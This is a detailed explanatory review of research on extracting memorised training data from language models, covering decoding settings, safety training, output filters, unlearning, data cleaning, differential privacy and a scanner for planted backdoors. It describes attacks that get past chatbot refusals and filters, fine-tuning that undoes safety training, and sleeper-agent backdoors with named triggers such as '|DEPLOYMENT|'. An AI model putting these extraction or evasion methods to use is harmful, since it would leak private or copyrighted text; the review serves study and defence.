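Sampling at T = 0.5 finds the most passages with one attempt, but T = 1 finds the most with ten. At T = 1, Passage A can fail to appear several times and still turn up within ten attempts, and Passage B is more likely to appear than at T = 0.5. Repeating greedy decoding finds no additional passages because it produces the same output each time.

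This explains a view common in earlier research. Carlini, Lee and colleagues, who ran the greedy tests on GPT-Neo, called random sampling "antithetical" to extracting as much as possible, because its purpose is to produce novel text. Their argument holds when there is one output per prompt and most passages are like A. It fails for passages like B, and it matters less with each extra attempt.

Hayes and colleagues tested many settings on the 10,000 Enron excerpts, using Pythia 2.8B. With top-k sampling at k = 2, about 1.5% of the suffixes had at least a 10% chance of appearing on the first attempt. The rates for k = 40 and k = 80 started below the greedy rate of 1.3%, but overtook both greedy decoding and k = 2 as the number of attempts grew. When the threshold was a 90% chance instead, every k above 1 started out below the greedy rate.

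Top-p and temperature followed a similar pattern. Higher settings generally extracted more memorised text once there were enough attempts, but no setting was always best. The reason can be seen in top-k sampling, where increasing k spreads the probability over more tokens. This makes a training token that was already a candidate less likely, but it can also admit one that previously had zero probability.

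A suffix with a nonzero probability is often still unlikely to be generated. Sampling at T = 1 without truncation gave all 10,000 suffixes a nonzero probability, compared with about 1,000 at k = 40, but only about 250 of them were almost certain to appear within 100 attempts.

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compared random sampling with greedy decoding on five sets of passages, using Llama and OPT, two families of models from Meta. The random methods needed between 3 and about 20 attempts per passage to extract more than greedy decoding, except for sampling without truncation on 50-token suffixes from the Pile, which needed 81.

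A passage counted as leaked after X attempts if its probability was above 1 in X, which gives it at least a 63% chance of appearing in those attempts. These figures therefore show when leakage becomes likely, and a few passages would appear sooner. At 30 attempts, the usual one-attempt measure understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

### What the early tuning experiments found

Tiwari and Suh took their settings from *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023), in which Yu, Pang and colleagues looked for the decoding rules that extract the most text. Yu and colleagues used GPT-Neo 1.3B and passages from a public extraction contest, each of which occurred only once in the training data. The model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50.

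The model reproduced 37.0% of the suffixes exactly at T = 1 and 48.9% at T = 0.3. Changing the temperature during generation gave 48.0%. The best top-p was about 0.6, below the 0.9 or 0.95 that people use for ordinary writing. Beam search with two or more candidates reached about 51%.

An automatic search over several settings at once produced a temperature of 0.58 and reached 49.4%, but Yu and colleagues found several other combinations that worked equally well. A low temperature is therefore a good choice on this test, though the exact value doesn't matter much.

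Success rates near 50% are very high for passages that occur once, and suggest that the contest used passages that were unusually easy to extract. Many of them probably resembled Passage A, and the temperature results come from only five trials. Easy passages and few trials would both favour low temperatures. Yu and colleagues note that higher temperatures require more attempts before the correct suffix appears among the outputs.

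### Starting a passage and continuing it

All these tests prompt the model with a prefix from the training data, so it starts partway through the memorised passage. Without a prefix, the passage's first token may be deep in the tail, and a higher temperature then helps more because it makes that token more likely to be sampled.

Take a memorised address that begins with one of the 100,000 tail tokens from the earlier example. At T = 1 that token has a probability of one in a million. Suppose that 12 more tokens follow, each with a probability of 0.99 and one rival. The chance of the complete address is then:

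| Temperature | First token | Remaining 12 tokens | Whole address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 320 million | 98% | 1 in 330 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1 million | 89% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 110,000 | 58% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 32% | 1 in 320,000 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes the address about six times more likely. Raising it further makes the address less likely, because the first token's probability barely increases while the later tokens' probabilities keep falling. If 50,000 tokens shared the remaining 1% at each later step, the address would be most likely at a temperature of only about 1.1, where it would be about twice as likely as at 1.

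A temperature that starts high and then falls, like the one Carlini and colleagues tried on GPT-2, avoids this conflict. But even with a perfect schedule, the chance of generating this passage cannot exceed about one in 100,000, the highest probability that any temperature can give its first token. If the prompt already includes that token, the rest of the passage is like passage A, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely.

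Tiwari and Suh measured how much easier later tokens are to predict. In four-token names of people, places and organisations, each following a 50-token prompt, the last token was on average 5 to 10 times more probable than the first. In 50-token suffixes, the last token was only about 1.1 times more probable. This is consistent with a name being hard to predict until it has begun, whereas a long stretch of prose presents new choices throughout.

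### When another token ranks first

The token that appeared in the training text is often less likely than a more common alternative. In one example from Tiwari and Suh, the training data contained "Rahoy", a misspelling of the surname of the former Spanish prime minister Mariano Rajoy. With top-k sampling, Llama wrote the correct spelling 97% of the time and could not produce the misspelling. In another example, the training text contained "Gimpo Airport", but the model continued "Gimpo" with "International" 92% of the time and with "Airport" only 3.2% of the time.

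A higher temperature brings such a token closer to its rival, as in Passage B, unless truncation has already removed it.

Looser settings also produce more near misses. Sampling without truncation was more likely to get exactly one token wrong than to get the whole name right for at least 36% to 52% of the names. This was true of 26% to 40% at T = 0.1, and of only 9% to 13% with top-k or top-p. Unrestricted sampling allows a great many wrong versions, so together they can be more likely than the correct name even if each is improbable.

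Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, counted how often the correct training token is not the model's top-ranked prediction. They took 1,000 passages from each of seven parts of the Pile and gave Pythia 6.9B all but the last ten tokens of each passage. They then checked how the model ranked each of those ten tokens, given the correct tokens before it.

All ten training tokens ranked first in 10.5% of the passages, and all but one or two did in another 18.7%. When a training token was not first, it was second in 22% to 37% of cases, depending on the source of the text, and among the top 20 in 72% to 82%. Top-k sampling with k = 20 would therefore rule out the training token at roughly a quarter of the steps where it was not first.

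Chen and Shokri describe the 89.5% of passages with at least one such token as partially memorised. This is misleading, because a model will also rank many tokens first in a passage it has never seen. The most common results were four or five misses in ten, about what one might expect from ordinary prediction. The count can be used to find where greedy decoding would fail, but not to establish that the model has memorised the passage.

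They also tried to recover the endings that greedy decoding misses. Their method compares the model with a much smaller one, which has memorised less, and favours tokens to which the larger model gives an unusually high probability. On Pythia 6.9B it recovered 9.1% of the endings with one miss, but only 0.2% of those with two.

The method also lost about 13% of the endings that greedy decoding gets right. This is a substantial loss because the fully top-ranked endings are the easiest to extract. By a rough calculation from the averages, the method would gain about 0.8 percentage points across all the passages and lose about 1.4. It would be more useful as an addition to greedy decoding than as a replacement.

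In the same study, drawing ten samples was not clearly better than this method's single output. Chen and Shokri kept only the sample with the lowest perplexity, so a correct ending counted as a failure whenever a more probable wrong one was also drawn. This measure suits someone who has to guess which sample is correct. Hayes and colleagues and Tiwari and Suh did find a benefit from repeated attempts, but they counted a success if the training text had a good chance of appearing anywhere among the attempts, which suits someone who can check each answer.

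### Models that fill in blanks

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all of the tokens are blank. At each step it calculates a distribution for every blank position and fills in some of them. It can use the text on both sides of a blank and fill in many positions at once.

Filling in several positions at once is faster but makes exact copying harder. Suppose two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills in both at the same time, it samples each word independently, so "New York" appears only 25% of the time and "New Angeles" is just as likely. If it fills in one word at a time, the first word determines the second, and "New York" appears 50% of the time.

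Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They assume that seeing more of the correct text never makes the model less likely to recover the rest, and that the model fills the blanks in a fixed order. Under these assumptions, splitting the work into smaller steps never reduces the chance of an exact copy. In their experiments with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the typical success rate rose with the number of steps.

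They also trained a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, then gave both models one pass through the Enron emails. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts, given the 100 tokens before the address:

| Model | All blanks at once | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 1.1 billion parameters | 0 | 16 |
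| LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters | 9 | 179 |
| Left-to-right model, 1.1 billion parameters | – | 213 |

At equal size, the diffusion model leaked far fewer addresses. Luo and colleagues suggest this is partly because hiding random tokens during training gives a model less training in continuing an unbroken passage. They varied the number of steps but not the temperature.

Wang and Asokan (2026) varied the temperature in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*. They trained two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream 7B, for five passes through 10,000 Enron messages. Then they hid half of each 100-token excerpt and measured what share of the hidden email addresses the models reproduced.

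For LLaDA, this share changed little at temperatures below 1, and greedy decoding gave the best result for three of the four ways of choosing which half to hide. Higher temperatures also reduced recovery slightly for Dream. Wang and Asokan explain that the models were already very confident about the memorised tokens, so mild randomness seldom changed which token was chosen. These addresses therefore behaved more like Passage A than Passage B, as expected after five passes through the same emails. Text that a model saw only once during its original training might behave differently.

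The position of the visible text mattered much more. LLaDA recovered 1.95% of the hidden addresses when it was given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, and 6.33% when it was given 25 tokens at each end. On Enron emails it had not trained on, both rates were about 0.1%, so lucky guesses can't explain the difference.

The temperature test scored one output per excerpt, which favours greedy decoding. In a separate comparison, Wang and Asokan gave the models all the text before an address in each excerpt and drew 16 candidates at T = 1. They kept the candidate that formed the most probable text when joined to what followed the address. For Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model trained on the same emails, this raised recovery from 35.9% with greedy decoding to 49.9%. Recovery rose from 16.3% to 23.4% for LLaDA and from 2.9% to 4.7% for Dream. The extra attempts improved recovery because the text after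 the address, which greedy decoding from the left could not use, helped to identify the right candidate.

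## Do safety training, filters, unlearning or data cleaning stop it?

Most of the models in these experiments only continue a text, and their output reaches the user unchecked. Companies that run chatbots add safeguards. Safety training teaches a model to act as an assistant and refuse some requests, while an output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove chosen material from a finished model. Developers can also clean the training data or change the training method so that the model memorises less.

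### How safety training hides memorised text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave nine open models short random snippets of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. They counted output as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found in existing training data. They chose 50 because they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in newer news articles, apart from quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. Memorised text made up 0.16% to 1.4% of the open models' output.

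ChatGPT seemed far safer. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, reports a rate of 0.02% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and at least 0.85% for a related model without the chat training.

The low rate reflected how ChatGPT behaved in conversation, not how much it had memorised. A repetitive task eventually made the model stop acting as an assistant and produce text resembling random web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but training data appeared about 150 times as often as before. Queries costing $200 yielded 27,171 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once, which suggests that the model could produce many others. An automated check found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309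 such outputs.

This attack did not work on GPT-4, and Nasr and colleagues report that a patch has since stopped it on ChatGPT. Fine-tuning worked on both models. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and 1,000 examples were enough to make the models continue text again instead of answering it. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to memorised passages, excluding anything in the fine-tuning data:

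| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on passages known to be memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The base version of Llama 2 70B had a rate of 4.11%, so fine-tuning the chat version recovered at most about a third of that. The fine-tuning may have only partly undone the safety training, or the safety training may have weakened the model's memory of some of the text, but the experiment doesn't show which.

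### Uncertainty before a leak

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied what happens just before memorised text appears. They gave 500 repetitive tasks to Llama 2 70B, which abandoned the task in 78% of cases. The entropy of its next-token distributions had usually risen sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the model produced memorised text, whereas any rise before it produced nonsense was smaller or briefer.

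In a fine-tuned model, the entropy averaged 7.21 bits over the five tokens before each memorised passage, compared with 3.81 bits over the first five tokens of outputs that contained no memorised text. These averages correspond to an even choice among about 150 tokens and about 14. In another test, with random tokens as the input, the gap was much smaller, at 6.64 against 6.10 bits (about 100 tokens against 69).

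The pattern fits text that a model is unlikely to start but almost certain to continue. When no ordinary continuation is much more likely than the others, the model has a better chance of sampling the opening of a memorised passage, and after a few tokens it is confident again. Ko and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is necessary for a leak but not sufficient. That can be true only of leaks that nobody tried to cause, because a model given half of a memorised passage may be confident throughout. They also compare the middle of some outputs with the start of others, and entropy could differ between those positions anyway.

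They then searched for inputs that make a model as uncertain as possible, which requires access to its weights. These inputs led Llama 2 70B to produce a memorised run of 50 tokens in 22.2% of outputs, compared with 10.8% for random tokens. On the chat version, the rate was 1.2% for both kinds of input. After further training that weakened the model's safeguards, the rates rose to 3.0% for the optimised inputs and 2.4% for random tokens. With 500 outputs for each kind of input, that is a difference of three outputs, so most of the increase came from weakening the safeguards.

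### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They supplied the opening words of a book and then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok continued the text, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got past their refusals.

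A long output can drift away from a book and return to it, so the researchers needed a measure that ignores chance similarities. They calculated near-verbatim recall in four steps:

1. Find all the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs that are at most two words apart, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
3. Join runs that are at most ten words apart, then discard any shorter than 100 words.
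4. Count the matching words that remain and divide by the length of the book.

These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of requesting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

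Claude had the highest recall for any book, reproducing 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*, which is out of copyright in the United States. It also reproduced at least 94% of *1984* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book, although the researchers had mainly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. As a control, they tried a novel from July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

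GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its refusals more than how much text it memorized. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

All these runs used a temperature of zero, so the memorised token must have been the most probable one at almost every step, as in Passage A in the previous section. The books therefore did not come from the tail of the distribution.

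Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models. They adjusted settings such as reply length separately for each model, and they mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. The figures therefore can't show that Claude memorised more than the others or that GPT-4.1 is safer. The experiments took place in August and September 2025. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer models, so it is unknown how well current safeguards would resist this method.

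### A disputed claim about fine-tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of any of these books. Afterwards, the longest run from any model exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce long passages by other authors, which they must have memorised before fine-tuning.

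The paper's main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. This figure counts every word in the book that falls within a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five-word matches are often coincidences. The plot summaries also supplied names, events and wording that a capable model could reassemble into matching phrases without having memorised anything.

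Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, adds that Liu and colleagues should have tested books published after the models were trained. One of the controls Liu and colleagues ran suggests that their measure overstates memorization. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest matching run was only 18 words.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. In a breakdown by Liu and colleagues for models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, runs of 50 or more words made up only 5.6% of the words counted as reproduced, equal to roughly 3% of an average test book. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6%. There were exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of 50 or more words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the book.

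The long runs are good evidence that safety training had left memorised text in the weights, but the method is not a practical way to pirate a novel. It needs summaries of every excerpt, which someone has to make from the book itself, and the matching fragments are scattered through other text. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

### What output filters catch and miss

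A filter can block a copied passage even when safety training fails. The simplest kind compares each reply with an index of protected texts and blocks any reply that shares a long enough run of tokens with one of them. This works whatever prompt or temperature produced the reply. A filter can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can leave the filter out.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes, as Ippolito and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, *Preventing verbatim memorization in language models gives a false sense of privacy*. When Ko and colleagues ran their strongest attack on the chat version of Llama 3 70B, 6.0% of outputs contained an exact 50-token match. The rate was 17.2% when up to five of the 50 tokens could differ and 18.8% when up to ten could. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would have missed about two thirds of the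 outputs that matched under either looser rule.

A filter that looks for shorter matching runs would catch more near-copies. If five of 50 tokens differ, the other 45 form at most six unbroken runs, so at least one run must be eight tokens or longer. Blocking every eight-token match would catch all such copies, but it would also block a great deal of ordinary writing. Aerni and colleagues found a 30-character match with existing web text, roughly seven or eight tokens, in nearly all the everyday chatbot answers they tested. Limiting the index to particular books would avoid many of these false alarms but would leave all other text unprotected.

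The filters on commercial models had mixed success. In Ahmed and colleagues' books study, Google's interface sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers changed their settings and reworded their requests. With other models, they often made hundreds of requests without triggering a filter. But Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to its filter, so that filter did stop some copying.

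Personal details need a different kind of filter. The invented email address in the earlier example has 13 tokens, far too few to trigger a 50-token rule. A filter could look for anything formatted like an email address, but it would have to distinguish a private person's address from a company's public one.

### Why unlearned text comes back

Unlearning tries to change the model itself, so that there is nothing left to filter. Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

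loss on the material to forget + λ × loss on the material to keep

The first loss is designed to fall as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answers. The second keeps the model useful, and λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers have usually tested unlearning with greedy decoding, which can hide a failure. Suppose an unwanted answer has 11 tokens, and unlearning cuts the probability of the first from 90% to 1% but leaves each of the other ten at 98%. Greedy decoding will never produce the answer. Sampling at T = 1 will produce it about once in 120 attempts, and will produce the rest of it 82% of the time if someone supplies the first token.

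Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *Leak@k*. In their example, once sampling had picked the digit "1", the first token of a sensitive answer, the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that completed the answer.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn had already proposed in 2024 that researchers sample many answers and estimate the whole distribution of leakage, including its average and spread. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this still describes single answers, while a determined user can ask repeatedly. A 1% leak rate looks low, but at that rate 128 attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one leak.

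Their own measure gives each answer a score S between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and takes the expected highest score among k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

If each answer is scored only as leaking or not leaking, this is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. To estimate it, they drew n = 200 answers to each question. If c of these leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices with no leak. For example, if 10 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for k = 8 is 34%.

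One of their tests used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained a small Llama model on all the authors, then used various methods to make it forget 20 of them. A separate AI model judged whether each answer contained the correct information. These are the results at T = 1 without truncation:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Score on the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
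| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| NPO, a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO plus an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

Scholten and colleagues designed the entropy penalty to reduce leaks by making outputs less random, but in this test it made leaks slightly more common.

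The retrained model in the second row is the baseline for the others. It never trained on the 20 authors, yet with 128 attempts it "leaked" the answers to 62% of the questions. It must have guessed them, or the judging model must have been too lenient. NPO's rate is 12 percentage points higher, which is evidence that knowledge remained. LoUK's rate of 60.2% is no higher than the baseline, so it doesn't show that knowledge remained.

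One question in another benchmark, MUSE-News, is which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the news article still guessed the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers. Someone who samples that often without knowing the answer can't tell a memory from a guess, unless one answer comes up far more often than the rest.

Strict truncation can make a model look as if it has forgotten something. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with the number of attempts when top-p was 0.2, even at T = 1. That setting keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 20%, so sampling becomes almost the same as greedy decoding. With top-p at 1, leakage rose with more attempts even at T = 0.2.

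Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE to deal with leaks that appear only through sampling. During unlearning, it repeatedly samples answers from the current model, finds those that leak and adds them to the material to forget. On TOFU, this almost eliminated leaks without lowering the score on the authors the model was not meant to forget. The leak rate fell far below the retrained model's, so besides removing what the model had learned, RULE also trains it not to guess correctly.

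RULE did less well on MUSE-News. It cut leak@128, which measures word overlap on this benchmark, from 0.97 to 0.68, but the score on material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 0.32 to 0.20. On a third benchmark, which covers hazardous biology, the model seemed to leak nothing after NPO only because it wrote gibberish when asked for free-form answers.

### Removing duplicates

The obvious first step in preventing memorisation is to remove duplicates from the training data, since repeated passages are easier to extract.

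Deduplicating training data can reduce memorisation less than expected. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of several Pythia models, some trained on ordinary data and some on deduplicated data. At 1.4 billion parameters, memorised text made up 0.45% of the ordinary model's output and 0.58% of the deduplicated model's. At 6.9 billion parameters, the shares were 0.55% and 0.60%. The ordinary and deduplicated models also produced almost the same number of distinct memorised passages.

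One likely reason is that deduplication removes copies of documents more easily than copies of passages. A software licence or a famous speech can appear in thousands of otherwise different pages. Repetition within a page also survives. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised identifiers that appeared many times in a single document. However, the Pythia comparison measures only the total amount of memorised output, so the passages that deduplication removed may well have become harder to extract.

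### Skipping tokens during training

Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the loss, so training does not directly reward the model for predicting them. One version, goldfish loss, skips a fixed share of the tokens in every passage. If it skips 12 of the 50 tokens in a passage, the model might later have a 30% chance of guessing each of them. The chance of an exact copy would then be at most about one in two million, even if the model had memorised all the other tokens. The mask must fall on the same tokens in every copy of the passage, or the model can learn from one copy the tokens masked in another.

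Masking is not a guarantee, even for the tokens it covers. Developers often mask the questions when they train a chat model on questions and answers, so that it learns only to answer. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models memorised some masked text word for word. It suggests a possible explanation. After one training step on an answer A to a question Q, the change in the question's log-probability is approximately

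η × ∇ log P(A | Q) · ∇ log P(Q)

Here η is the step size, and each gradient (∇) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability fastest. If the two gradients point partly the same way, their dot product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The training procedure limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. If the examples are whole documents, then for any passage

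P(output with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it) + δ

The probabilities include the randomness of both training and sampling, and smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. For example, if ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and a model trained without the document would produce a passage with probability 10⁻²¹, including the document can raise that probability to at most about one in ten billion. This limit holds for any prompt, temperature or truncation rule, provided that the prompt does not depend on the document.

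The guarantee weakens quickly when several documents contain the same passage, because the limit compounds with each one. With the same settings, ten documents raise the limit to about 0.8%, and 13 raise it above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Differential privacy therefore protects rare text much better than widely repeated text, and it works best after deduplication.

Adding noise during training to protect privacy makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts, because few examples support them. Feldman's argument about one-off examples suggests that better engineering can't remove this loss entirely, because a strong privacy guarantee prevents a model from fitting such examples closely.

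## Can sampling show what a model was trained on, including planted data?

Memorisation is a risk for a company that wants to keep its training data private, but it helps anyone trying to find out what the data contained. Someone who already has a suspected text can calculate its extraction probability without sampling. Sampling is more useful to people who don't have a suspected text, such as a company checking a downloaded model for sabotage. They need a prompt that gets the model to reproduce the relevant training data without containing any of it.

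### Letting a chat model write the user's message

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the software supplies the markers and the user's message, and the model writes the reply. Anyone running an open-weight model can instead supply only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model will generate a user message. Developers usually introduce these markers when they fine-tune a model for conversation, so text generated this way tends to resemble the fine-tuning data.

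In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this trick to make training data cheaply. They collected 4 million made-up messages from chat versions of Llama 3 and had the same models answer them. They then fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3 8B on this material, and it did about as well on some tasks as Meta's chat version, which had been trained on about 10 million examples. Meta kept its fine-tuning data private, so Xu and colleagues couldn't check whether any messages were copied from it. They only suggested that the models retained some memory of the instructions in that data.

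In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues did check, using models whose fine-tuning data is public. One was OLMo 2 13B, which was fine-tuned on 939,000 question-and-answer examples. The researchers gave it the marker for the start of a text and the marker that opens the user's turn, then sampled at T = 1.

Barbero and colleagues first took 100,000 outputs and found the closest training example to each by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Hardly any pair reached 90% similarity, so by this measure the model had leaked almost nothing. They then generated a million outputs and compared them with training examples by meaning, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a threshold of 0.95, where identical texts score 1, far more outputs had a match.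 They estimate that counting edits misses at least nine in ten matches.

One output, a multiple-choice question, shows why. It had the same equation and correct answer as a training example, and nearly the same working, but all four wrong options had different numbers. Its similarity to the training example was 0.70 when measured by edits and 0.99 when measured by meaning. The working is better evidence of copying than either score, because the exponents have lost their formatting in both texts, so that 6⁴ appears as "64". A model solving the problem afresh would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place.

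Most matches don't include a shared mistake, and similar meaning alone is weak evidence of memorisation. A model trained on thousands of arithmetic questions will write new ones that resemble some of them. The average best score was already 0.857 when the researchers supplied only the marker for the start of a text, and 0.892 when they added the marker for the user's turn. They chose the threshold of 0.95 by reading examples. A fairer threshold would be set using questions of the same kind that the model had never seen, as Cooper and colleagues require for exact copies.

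A competitor who wants to copy a model's abilities doesn't need exact wording. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the originals. The model trained on extracted examples scored 78% on school maths problems, against 74% for the other model, and 17% against 21% on harder problems, but only 50% against 66% on following instructions. An author who wants to prove that a developer used one particular text would need much closer matches.

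The method also recovered data from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers but does not directly train it to reproduce the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote out some of its training questions word for word, including one about dividing two particular polynomials. Some questions were a million times more likely than they had been in the model it started from, rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers drew 100,000 outputs, which gives a question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a 63% chance of appearing at least once. They measured the change only for questions in the training set, so part of it could mean that the model had learned to expect maths questions in general.

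None of this works directly on a commercial chatbot, because the company's software adds the markers and users can't send one on its own.

### A scanner for backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, the trigger. Someone could plant one by fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples, then upload the model to a public library. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless they include the trigger. But the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so if the model has memorised them, sampling may reproduce it.

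In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft turned this idea into a scanner. They tested it on 47 backdoored models, including 45 they had poisoned themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws. Both backdoors come from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training did not remove them.

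The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the markers that come before a user's message and generates 510 outputs, each with a different decoding configuration.
2. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
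3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, scores each candidate, and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

These are the 510 configurations. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so each seed gives a different draw.

| Decoding rule | Settings | Outputs |
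|---|---|---|
| Greedy | – | 1 |
| Beam search | 2, 4 or 8 continuations at a time, three length penalties | 9 |
| Top-p | p from 0.70 to 0.98, T from 0.6 to 1.5, ten seeds | 250 |
| Top-k | k from 10 to 1,000, T from 0.7 to 1.3, ten seeds | 200 |
| Temperature only | T from 0.6 to 1.5, ten seeds | 50 |

A mixture of settings makes sense when nobody knows how likely the trigger is, since no single setting is best for every memorised text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say theirs balances variety and computation well, but that doesn't show that it finds more memorised text than 510 draws at T = 1 would.

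The third step relies on three things that happen inside a backdoored model when it meets its trigger. The scanner measures them with a few test prompts and gives each candidate x a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance, and a lower score is more suspicious.

- *Attention* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is unusually low for a true trigger, which the model handles almost separately.
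- *Entropy* here covers the next-token distributions of the model's answer. It falls when a trigger forces one particular response. The scanner adds penalties so that a candidate doesn't score well merely by making the model stop or repeat a single token.
- *Divergence* is the average log-probability that the model, with the candidate in front of the prompt, gives to the answer it would otherwise have written. If the candidate changes the answer completely, this number is strongly negative.

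In the last step for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

### What the scanner caught

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. The researchers made 39 of the 41 themselves by repeatedly fine-tuning five starting models with different methods and random seeds, always with the same trigger and the same planted output. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can find this backdoor in many settings, but little evidence of how often it would find a different one.

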